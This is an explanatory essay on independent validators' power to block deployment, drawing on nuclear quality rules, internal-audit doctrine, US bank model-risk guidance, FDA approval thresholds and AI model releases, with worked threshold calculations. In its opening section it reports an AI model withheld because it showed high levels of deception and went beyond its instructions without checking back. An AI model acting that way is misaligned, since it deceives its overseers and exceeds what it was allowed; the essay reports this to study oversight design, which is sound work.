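# The power of an independent validator to block deployment: design, limits and precedents in banking, medicines, aviation and AI

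## What a right to block deployment consists of

Some organisations in banking, medicine, aviation and AI development use an independent validator, a person or unit that judges whether a model or product is fit for use and that did not build it, sell it or depend on its release. Some validators have blocking authority, a formal right to prevent the deployment, release or use of a model or product, or to halt use already begun. Others can only give an opinion, and the manager who receives it is free to go ahead.

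The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the refusal but called it "seemingly unilateral". A company with a financial interest in having the best model on the market had made the decision alone, and Jackson thought it negligent to rely on any private company for that.

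A refusal that everyone agrees with doesn't show whose view would have prevailed in a dispute. To determine whether Jain's staff could have held the model back if the chief executive had wanted to ship it, one has to look at the rules and at who can change them or dismiss the people who apply them.

### Validation and independence

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations. Validation produces a finding about the model, and the decision to deploy is separate. A validator can find a serious flaw and still think limited use is better than none, and a manager can accept a clean finding but drop the product because it costs too much. US bank supervisors also want "effective challenge", which means expert, independent criticism by people with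 the standing to get a model changed. That standing gives them influence but not a right to block deployment.

Independence is harder to define. One attempt is Appendix B, the US regulation on quality assurance in nuclear plants, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The people who check a design must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organisation. They must also report high enough in management to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The NRC (2009), the US nuclear regulator, used that clause in its slides to explain the independence of the quality function. Text from the industry standard NQA-1, reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, has almost the same clause without the words about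 safety. The small difference is that Appendix B requires protecting checkers from the budget and the deadline only where these conflict with safety.

A checker who took no part in the work may still feel pressure to meet the launch date, and one who is free of that pressure may still report to the person who set the date. Appendix B has strict rules about who did the work, but it requires only "sufficient" independence from pressure and doesn't define "sufficient". It has no clause on who may dismiss the checker.

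### The three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, sort these roles into three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) restated the scheme as its Three Lines Model and updated the paper in September 2024. First-line staff build products and deliver them to clients, using models to do so. Second-line staff help control the risk by providing what the IIA calls "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the company governs itself and manages its risks adequately. The board delegates running the company to management but remains accountable for the company as a whole.

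A validator inside a company normally belongs to the second line. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their challenge is part of how managers reach decisions. A second-line validator is therefore still part of management even when reporting directly to the board, as the IIA allows and some financial regulators require. Such a validator can still meet the definition of an independent validator above, which requires distance from the builders and sellers and from any stake in release.

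Internal auditors have more distance, but they would lose it if they held the veto. They keep their independence by taking no management decisions, and refusing a release is a management decision. An auditor who had blocked a product in March could not give the board a disinterested opinion in June on whether the company's release decisions were sound. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* says that where auditors take on first- or second-line roles, the board must get its assurance about those activities from somebody else. Auditors may still give advice, so long as they stay free of management's interference and responsibilities. This is professional doctrine, not an experimental result, but the conflict it describes is easy to see.

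The boundary is less clear in proposals for AI companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors examine release gates, escalation and override controls to check whether the procedure for stopping a model works, which is ordinary third-line work. It also proposes audits of the models themselves, covering dangerous capabilities and the reliability of safeguards, and describes these audits as directly gating releases. If a launch has to wait for the audit, the auditor can at least delay it, and on the IIA's reasoning somebody else should then check how the auditor uses that power.

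### Five powers that are easy to confuse

Safety staff described as able to "stop" a product may have any of the powers in this table, but only the last two are blocking authority in the full sense.

| Power | What the holder can do | Who settles the matter | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | The manager responsible | Deployment proceeds |
| Escalate | Take a disagreement to someone more senior | The senior person or the board | Deployment proceeds |
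| Delay | Hold deployment for a set time or until a set task is complete | The manager, once the delay ends | Deployment proceeds |
| Refuse approval | Withhold a consent that deployment needs | The holder, barring an override | Deployment normally waits |
| Halt use | Stop something already in service | The holder, barring an override | Use continues |

Escalation moves the decision to someone more senior. Appendix B guarantees quality staff "direct access" to the levels of management they need, and the IIA wants the chief auditor to have private sessions with the board. How much this achieves depends on who makes the decision, because a chief executive who has announced a launch date may be more committed to it than the project manager is.

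OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how delay differs from refusal. The company slowed its release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach "critical", a threshold in OpenAI's own framework for dangerous capabilities. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, it became the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, and the company still released it on September 3. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. The delay ended in something close to conditional approval, which is permission to deploy before all defects are fixed, subject to limits, deadlines or extra monitoring. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was given no later release date. That refusal applied only to that version, and Jackson reports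 that OpenAI will go on building future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model.

A long enough delay can have the effect of a refusal. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a three-month delay takes up most of the time a model is new, so a validator with a formal right only to delay deployment may have more power than that right suggests.

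A validator can block deployment by refusing approval only if deployment requires approval. A clear example of such a requirement is the hold point in nuclear construction, a stage at which an inspector must witness or inspect something. Under Appendix B, work "shall not proceed" past a hold point without the consent of the company's designated representative, who does not have to argue for stopping it. Appendix B does not require hold points everywhere, but where they are required, the documents for the job must show them.

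Once a product is in use, the burden shifts to whoever holds the power to stop it, because the product keeps running unless they act. The holder has to notice a fault, act on it, and often face customers who have come to rely on the product. EFCOG's text of NQA-1 extends the authority of quality staff to this stage. They can ensure that further "processing, delivery, installation, or use is controlled" until someone has properly dealt with a defect, though "controlled" may mean less than stopped. The holder also needs a physical or technical way to stop the product. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once users have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them, so a validator can block such a model only before release.

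### What "unrestricted" can mean

People who call for an unrestricted veto may want the validator to be able to block on any ground, block any product, block at any time, or block without being overridden. In practice, a validator can have some of these powers without the others. In the strict sense, unrestricted blocking authority is the first of these powers, a right to block for any reason the validator judges sufficient, even when the product has passed every preset test.

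Most quality rules instead set the test in advance. Appendix B requires acceptance criteria in the written instructions and acceptance limits in the design documents, so an inspector who rejects a part can point to the limit, and a builder who disagrees can measure again. But a preset test catches only the problems its author thought of, which is a greater weakness for a new AI model than for a weld. A right to refuse on judgement covers hazards nobody foresaw, but it also allows refusals based on a hunch, a grudge or an honest mistake, and gives the builder little to appeal against. It can be hard on the holder too, who has to defend "I am not satisfied" against a launch date with no failed test to cite. The GPT-6.1 Astra refusal could be either type. Jackson reports poor scores on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a "bar" may be a fixed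 score or a judgement about the scores as a whole.

A right to block any product is broader than it sounds. Appendix B covers only the safety-related functions of a plant, and the bank supervisors' guidance excludes generative AI altogether. An AI developer's own staff can also use a model for months before any customer sees it, and a right to block release would not stop them. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025 that external assessors still largely did not examine the risks of such internal use.

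A right to block deployment at any time would combine the power to refuse a launch with the power to halt deployment afterwards. Many holders have only one of these powers. A hold point, for example, gives the inspector control at one stage but not between stages.

An override is someone else's decision to let deployment go ahead after the validator has refused it. Nearly every system allows some form of override, mainly for reasons of accountability. The IIA makes the board ultimately accountable for governance, and Appendix B leaves the licence applicant responsible for quality even when contractors do the checking. A board unable to reverse a validator would have to answer for decisions it could not make. Validators also make mistakes, and someone needs to be able to correct a wrong refusal, which can keep a useful medicine from patients. The case against overrides is that the people with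 the power to use them tend to be those with the most to gain from release. Abolishing the formal override does not fully remove that problem, since anyone who can replace the validator can get a different answer.

### Questions for comparing one power with another

Titles and policy language are poor guides to what the holder of a blocking right can do. "Veto", "sign-off" and "final say" can each describe a decision that someone else can reverse with one phone call. Six questions give a better indication.

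1. Who holds the power, and who can dismiss them? The IIA gives the hiring and firing of the chief auditor to the board, so that a manager whose work fails an audit cannot remove the person who failed it. A validator whose salary, bonus or next post depends on the head of the product division has no such protection.

2. What does it cover? The answer has to include changed versions as well as new products. Appendix B puts design changes through controls matching those for the original design. Without a clause of that sort a builder can get approval for one thing and deploy another. That is a form of bypass, meaning deployment that never went through the validator.

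3. What triggers it? A review may begin automatically at a fixed stage, when a test score crosses a threshold, or when the builder submits the product. In the last case the builder has a say in whether the validator ever sees it. Appendix B tries to limit accidental bypassing through stamps, tags and labels that show which items have passed inspection. A tag does less against someone who means to go round the inspector.

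4. What is the default on silence, that is, what happens if the validator does not decide? At a hold point the work waits, and the builder has every reason to supply what the inspector asks for. If approval follows automatically after thirty days, the builder can gain by answering slowly, and an overworked validator approves things without having read them.

5. Who can override a refusal, and on what record? Appendix B requires inspection records to identify the inspector, the results, whether they were acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. A signed override with reasons lets a board, a court or an accident investigator see later who accepted the risk. An override by conversation leaves the validator's refusal looking as if it had never happened.

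6. What information and staff does the holder have? The IIA asks for "unfettered access" to people, resources and data on behalf of auditors, and a validator needs at least as much, because nobody can refuse a product over a fault they had no means of finding. Gomez and colleagues set out the range for AI companies, from organisation charts and written policies through incident records and staff interviews to model evaluations, logs and code. The technical material gives the best evidence and carries the greatest security risk if it leaks, so companies have a respectable reason to withhold the material a validator most needs.

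## When a formal right to block changes the outcome

A validator can have an undisputed right to block releases and still never affect one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic explanation, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who has the right to decide but knows little about the options usually does best to accept the proposal of someone who knows more.

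### Why an uninformed decision-maker says yes

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals, such as a board and its managers. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. Each project brings the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career, but at the start neither can tell the projects apart. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse.

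Both then decide how much effort to put into finding out. The principal learns every project's payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does so with probability e. Her best project earns her B. His favourite is worth b to him and earns her αB on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far his choice suits her. In the same way, her favourite is worth βb to him. Their expected payoffs are:

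- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − her cost of effort
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − his cost of effort

With probability E, the principal is informed and picks her own favourite. With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. He then proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because her payoff from accepting, αB, is more than the zero she would get by refusing. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the agent's favourite is chosen 64% of the time and the principal's 20%, although she could overrule him every time.

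A validator who relies on the developer's tests is like an uninformed principal, who can still refuse a model but has no basis for choosing which ones to refuse. JPMorgan's validators depended on the developer in this way when they approved a risk model in 2012.

The basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal, which is not true of an unsafe product. Aghion and Tirole address this in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money, and the agent can provide verifiable evidence, an uninformed principal can refuse every project until the agent rules out the harmful one. A validator with no testing staff could follow the same policy, but only if the evidence is easy to check.

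A clean test result is weak evidence that an AI model is free of rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would pass a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, 95% of the time. A skilled attack on the model can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. But to interpret a failed attack, the validator needs to know how often the same method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous and against an acceptable one. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate.

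Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal investigates less, and so is less informed, when she trusts the agent more, has too many subordinates to supervise, or faces an urgent decision. A product that will soon be obsolete gets a cursory look, because each week of investigation uses up a large part of its useful life. An agent whose aims differ enough from hers also does better by withholding information that would help her investigate, since she would use it to overrule him. Giving a validator a veto can therefore make developers less forthcoming.

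### How likely harm has to be

Even a well-informed validator will rarely be certain, and needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a refusal. Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, L the harm from releasing an unsafe model, and D the cost of blocking a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pL. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. The validator should block when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

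p > D/(D + L)

If deploying an unsafe model would do 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (L = 99D), the validator should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe (D/(100D)). A validator who is 98% sure that a model is safe should therefore still block it, because the remaining 2% is above that threshold.

The rule assumes that blocking an unsafe model costs nothing, but in practice the company loses revenue whether or not the model is safe. If a block costs D in both cases, the threshold becomes D/L. The change is small at L = 99D, where the threshold rises from 1% to 1.01%, but at L = 2D it rises from 33% to 50%.

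Doctors have a rule of the same form for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with L and H with D gives the blocking rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment should prevent. A validator would make the same mistake if it defined an unsafe model as one that will cause an accident, then reduced L because an accident might not happen.

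Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI releases to calculate how much testing they need. Suppose a regulator treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would produce the harm in 1% of answers and a safe model at half that rate, the regulator would need a test of about 915 prompts with no harmful answers to justify release. If the unsafe model's rate were one in 10,000, and the safe model's again half that, the test would need about 92,000 prompts. The first test is easy to run, but the second is about 44 times the size of the largest public test suite that Kaur reviewed.

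### What overrides and bypasses do to the numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. A company builds 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. Its validator detects 80% of the unsafe ones, wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and blocks every model it flags. The last column assumes that L = 20D.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
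| No review | 10 | 0 | 200D |
| Review, no overrides | 2 | 9 | 49D |
| Managers override half the refusals | 6 | 4.5 | 124.5D |
| The same, and a fifth of models bypass review | 6.8 | 3.6 | 139.6D |

With no overrides, the validator stops eight of ten unsafe models, and the other two are deployed. If managers override half the refusals at random, four of those eight are deployed as well, for a total of six. If a fifth of the models also bypass review, two unsafe models never reach the validator. It misses 1.6 of the other eight and refuses 6.4, and managers release half of those it refuses. The number of unsafe models deployed is then 2 + 1.6 + 3.2, or 6.8.

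Bypassing review adds little here because the example assumes that the models that skip it are no worse than average. But builders have the most reason to bypass review with the models they are worried about. If half of the ten unsafe models bypassed review, the company would release eight of them.

Overrides also reduce the value of better testing. Raising detection from 80% to 90% stops one more in every ten unsafe models if refusals are final, but only one more in every twenty if managers reverse half of the refusals.

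The case for allowing overrides is that nine of the 17 models the validator refuses are safe. Random overrides are still a poor remedy, because they release four unsafe models along with 4.5 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if L is less than 1.125D. An override helps when the person making it knows something the validator didn't. A refused model in this example has a 47% chance of being unsafe, and at L = 20D the threshold for blocking is just under 5%. To bring the risk below that, new evidence would have to be about 18 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Proof that the validator's test was faulty might be that strong, but a launch date is not evidence about safety.

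New information about the harm from delay can also justify an override. If a refused medicine turns out to be the only treatment for a fatal disease, that harm, D, may be many times what the validator assumed, and the threshold rises with D.

In this example, the validator's best decision also depends on the quality of the test. A model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe (2 in 83). At L = 99D, where the threshold is 1%, the validator should refuse every model, including those that pass. The test helps the validator decide which models to approve only when L is between 1.125D and 40.5D. A validator with no test knows only that one model in ten is unsafe, and so should approve everything when L is below 9D and refuse everything when it is above. Few companies would keep a validator who refused everything, so in practice one without a test is likely to approve.

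### A veto that is hardly ever used

If a validator reviews 200 models and refuses none, the veto may be working well because developers fixed or dropped doubtful models that they expected it to refuse, or the validator may be approving everything it receives. Aghion and Tirole noticed the same difficulty in measuring real authority, because a count of how often superiors overrule their subordinates needs correcting for the proposals that subordinates never make.

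Whether a veto deters a developer depends on what the developer can gain by applying anyway. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models an applicant who has a private view of how good a product is, knows the standard of proof, and decides whether to submit the product. The paper checks this model against data on drug approvals. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) argues that high profits encourage companies to run trials even of drugs they doubt, which increases the share of bad drugs that get through. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) extends the argument to AI developers, who may submit borderline or bad models if they know the test's error rate and the market is valuable enough. An application fee can deter developers of non-compliant models from applying.

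In the example above, an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing review. If release is worth R to the developer and applying costs C, the developer expects to profit from submitting the model when C is less than 0.2R. If managers override half the refusals, the chance of release rises to 60%, and the developer expects to profit when C is less than 0.6R. Overrides therefore release some of the unsafe models the validator catches and encourage developers to submit more unsafe models.

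Merger control provides some evidence that real refusals deter. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*, which compared merger policy across jurisdictions and over time, found that companies notified fewer mergers in the periods after an authority had blocked some. VoxEU's *Competition policy at work* reports research suggesting that authorities may be weakening this effect by attaching remedies to mergers instead of prohibiting them. However, studies of American mergers disagree about how much enforcement deters. A fall in notifications also doesn't show whether the missing mergers were harmful. Some companies redesign a deal instead of dropping it, as Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is ‘too permissive’* points out, and a count of deals would miss that.

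Even a weak check may have some effect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, considers a regulator that accepts a company's own records with little verification. The company might still do more testing, because good records could make approval faster or more certain. But a company that expects nobody to check may improve only its paperwork, and this argument about incentives is not backed by any measured effect.

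To tell whether a rarely used right to block is deterring weak submissions or simply not being exercised, an organisation needs records that begin before the formal submission. If developers withdrew, delayed or retrained a model after a warning from the validator, dated drafts and test results will show the change. The list of abandoned projects should give the reason each was dropped. Useful records of the validator's work include the hours spent on each review, tests run independently of the developer, and questions that led to a change. Serious faults that appear after release, and that an ordinary review should have caught, suggest that the validator isn't examining models properly.

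A more direct check is to submit something known to be defective. Airports already do this with security screeners. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to keep screeners alert to threats they almost never see. A company could similarly submit a deliberately flawed model to its normal review without telling the validator. One approval would prove little, but a validator who approved several such models could not claim to deter anyone.

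### The objections

Adding a checker can make everyone else less careful. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the main passages. People may do less because they expect a colleague to catch the problem, or take bigger risks because they feel protected. An added component can also cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan cites the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misplaced confidence. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, stopped supporting a postponement after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold weather disabled both seals. Other accounts of the disaster put more weight on pressure to launch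 or on NASA's gradual acceptance of risk.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed that guards affect one another but questioned how strongly. In one of Sagan's calculations, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard, and the force no longer became worthless. There was no public data to show which version was right, so Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out. In *Redundancy in Designs* (2006), Yellman also thought the pitfalls of redundancy were exaggerated. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that reduced effort made security less efficient, but shared failures, such as infiltrators among the guards, made security worse.

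Experiments on double-checking give similar results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than first inspectors did. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The first inspectors, whose position is most like a developer's, did not reduce their effort. Cymek cites an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant in which two people monitoring at the same time reduced their effort so much that together they checked no more than one person would. The participants had no product to launch, so these results are only a rough guide to how developers behave.

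Developers may take less care when a validator checks their work, and whether the validator still reduces risk depends on how much their care falls. If developers catch 90% of unsafe models and the validator catches 80% of the rest, 2% of unsafe models get through. The developers' detection rate would have to fall below 50% before more got through than with no validator. This assumes the validator makes different mistakes from the developers. A validator who reuses the developers' tests will miss the same unsafe models, and then even a slight fall in the developers' care can make things worse.

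A different objection is that validators block too often, because people blame them more for harm than for delay. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this complaint about the US medicines regulator, the FDA. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but the people who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". Under the blocking rule, such a validator sets D too low. If L is 9D, the threshold should be 10%, but a validator who gives delay only a tenth of its true weight will block at about 1%.

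The FDA's record doesn't show a uniform bias towards caution. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug would best balance the harms to patients with different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, where patients had no good treatment, it was 27.9%, compared with the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so the usual standard was too lax. These results support setting a separate threshold for each kind of product, with L and D written down beforehand, more than they support removing the veto. Inside a company, the validator may also be under pressure to approve too readily, because colleagues feel a missed launch immediately, while the harm may fall on strangers years later.

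The objection AI companies have most reason to raise is that a rival will release a similar model anyway. This is partly valid, because L should include only the harm that a release adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm from AI-assisted hacking, likewise separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds. If L is 99D but there is a 90% chance that a rival would cause the same harm regardless, the added harm is 9.9D. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 9%, so the validator should still refuse a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe.

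The 90% is also easy to overstate, and the people estimating it often want to release the model. A rival's model may arrive later or have different faults, and two unsafe models can do more damage than one. If every company reasons this way, each release gives the next company a reason to release too. A legal veto that covers every company would weaken this argument, at least within one country.

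A validator can also approve some kinds of access to a model and block others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared several kinds of access to the most advanced models as of June 2026. On its provisional figures, the expected harm from hacking was clearly within the proposed limit only when models were used inside the company. Access for vetted customers might also meet the limit, but only if independent audits confirmed that customer checks, monitoring and protection against model theft worked well enough.

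## Model validators in banks: what supervisors ask for

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value bonds and estimate how much a trading desk might lose in a day. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The inputs can be expert opinions, as long as the output is a number. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

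SR 11-7 was the main American text on bank validators for fifteen years, until the three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. Both the old and new versions address the risk that a model may contain an error and the risk that people may use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. A formula fitted to mortgage defaults while house prices were rising could be accurate for those years and badly wrong once prices fall.

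### What validators check

The 2017 version of the text, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Validators judge conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design makes sense, by reviewing the developers' evidence for the theory, data and assumptions and comparing the approach with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output moves. If a small change in one assumption doubles the estimated loss, the model may be unstable. They test extreme inputs to help find where the model stops working.

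Monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data are still complete and accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the estimates stay reasonably close to those of a comparable model. They also study what the FDIC calls "overrides", cases in which users ignored or altered the model's output. If loan officers often reverse the model's decisions and usually turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

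Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. The FDIC's example is value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Suppose a validator objects to a model when this happens five or more times in a year. Chance alone would lead the validator to object to a correct model in about 11% of years. If the model were faulty and losses exceeded its estimates twice as often as they should, the validator would still miss the fault in 44% of years.

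Those figures assume that each day is independent of the last. The FDIC also wants banks to check whether the bad days come in clusters, which can happen when a model adjusts too slowly to a volatile market.

The agencies gave a good reason for not relying on the criticism that a model's users provide. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an estimate that works in their favour. A trader whose limit rises because a new model gives a lower estimate of risk has little reason to ask whether the model is right.

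### Who could stop a model under the 2011 guidance

The 2011 guidance made "effective challenge" its guiding principle and described it as depending on validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and the bank pays them for the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Validators also need influence, because without it the bank can ignore even an excellent review. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature inside the bank and support from senior managers.

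The agencies then divided the power to act on a bad model among several roles.

| Role | What the 2011 guidance assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Business unit that owns the model | Answer for its use and performance, have it validated, and hand over all the information validators need |
| Validation staff | Challenge developers and users, and take findings higher |
| The person or unit they report to | Have enough influence to get problems fixed in time |
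| Risk-control staff | Restrict the use of models, monitor limits, and grant temporary exceptions |
| Senior management | Review the findings and take prompt remedial action |
| Board of directors | Keep model risk within its tolerance and direct changes where needed |
| Internal audit | Check that everyone else follows the policies |

The guidance gave validators "explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to elevate their findings", but it said that control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". One department could hold both roles, and in some banks the head of validation may have had something close to a veto, but the guidance did not require this.

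The strongest clauses do not specify who decides. If validation reveals significant deficiencies, the model should not be used, or should be used "only under very tight constraints", until the deficiencies are resolved. If they are too severe to fix within the model's framework, "the model should be rejected". A bank could give that decision to its chief validator, its chief risk officer or a committee on which the business had a majority. The agencies also did not specify whether "restrict" included a complete ban or only measures such as a cap on trades that depend on the model.

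The guidance allowed what amounted to conditional approval in two cases. Control staff could let a model skip the usual validation procedures, but only temporarily. These exceptions were meant to come with other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime. If a bank had too little data to validate a model fully, it had to document the gap, tell senior management and users, and compensate with other controls.

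The guidance had no procedure for cases where a validator wanted to reject a model and an executive wanted to use it. Banks were to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, so an examiner might find the disagreement later. But the guidance did not require a signed override with reasons or protect the validator from dismissal. Senior management was responsible for assigning competent staff.

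One reason to spread the power in this way is that a bank that withdraws its only model for valuing a set of loans still has to value them the next day, whereas a company that holds back a new product can keep selling the old one. The bank may do better to keep the flawed model and add a safety margin, check the results against another model, or limit the business that relies on it. The agencies accepted such measures but warned against using them as an excuse not to improve the model. If the underlying estimate is wrong, a margin that looks cautious may not be.

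The 2011 text also suggested judging validators' influence by a record of "actual instances" in which validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. Unlike a count of refusals, such a record includes models that developers fixed before anyone had to refuse them. It can still mislead if the changes are trivial.

### What changed in April 2026

The replacement, SR 26-2, is shorter and much less prescriptive. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, and still want challengers to have "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Taken literally, that is a demanding standard, but it describes the qualities of a good challenger, and the agencies removed most of the clauses that had told banks what challengers should be able to do.

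| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging developers | Validators have "explicit authority" | Challengers have standing and influence; no explicit grant of authority |
| Escalation | Validators can take findings higher | No equivalent clause |
| Restricting use | Control staff have the authority | Limits on use are one possible control; nobody in particular has the authority to impose them |
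| Serious defects | Bar, tightly constrain or reject the model | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines and limits | Possible in cases such as "an urgent business need"; inform stakeholders and choose controls |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in development or use and no stake in the result | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
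| Information | Owners provide everything validators need | No equivalent duty |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Board and senior management | Specific duties for both | No mention of either |

The new text therefore no longer includes the powers to escalate, restrict and reject. Banks can still keep them in their own policies, and a large bank that spent fifteen years building a validation department is unlikely to abolish it quickly. But validators facing a reluctant executive can no longer cite, as they could in 2025, a current statement by three federal agencies that a severely deficient model should be rejected.

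The clause on urgent business needs may matter more than the missing veto. The 2011 rules already allowed banks to use some models before full validation, and a sudden market crisis may justify doing so. But the 2026 guidance sets no deadline for completing validation, even as an example, and doesn't identify who decides that a need is urgent. If the business unit decides, it can start using a model before the validators can object, and after a few months it can argue that withdrawing the model would be too disruptive.

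The new definition of a model is also narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The 2011 text singled out user-built spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". Spreadsheets contributed to JPMorgan's London Whale trading losses in 2012, although the risk model they fed would still count as a model under the new definition.

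The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The 2011 guidance applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to its size and use of models, but the FDIC generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies cite rules they adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who wants a bank to listen to its validators therefore has to show that ignoring them is unsafe or illegal, which is harder than showing that the bank departed from a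 recommended procedure.

Recent measures that raise the threshold for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism may make that harder still. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop them, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

The agencies defend the new approach as proportionate. They argue that a procedure that suits one bank may be wrong for another, and that the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. There is some sense in this, because a department that revalidates hundreds of minor models every year has less time for the few that could cause the bank to fail, and separate reporting lines don't make a careless review any better. It is a weaker argument for removing the power to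 restrict or reject a model, since the agencies could have kept that power for the most important ones and relaxed everything else.

The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the model-risk booklet from the agency's handbook for examiners. In 2025, the agency had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

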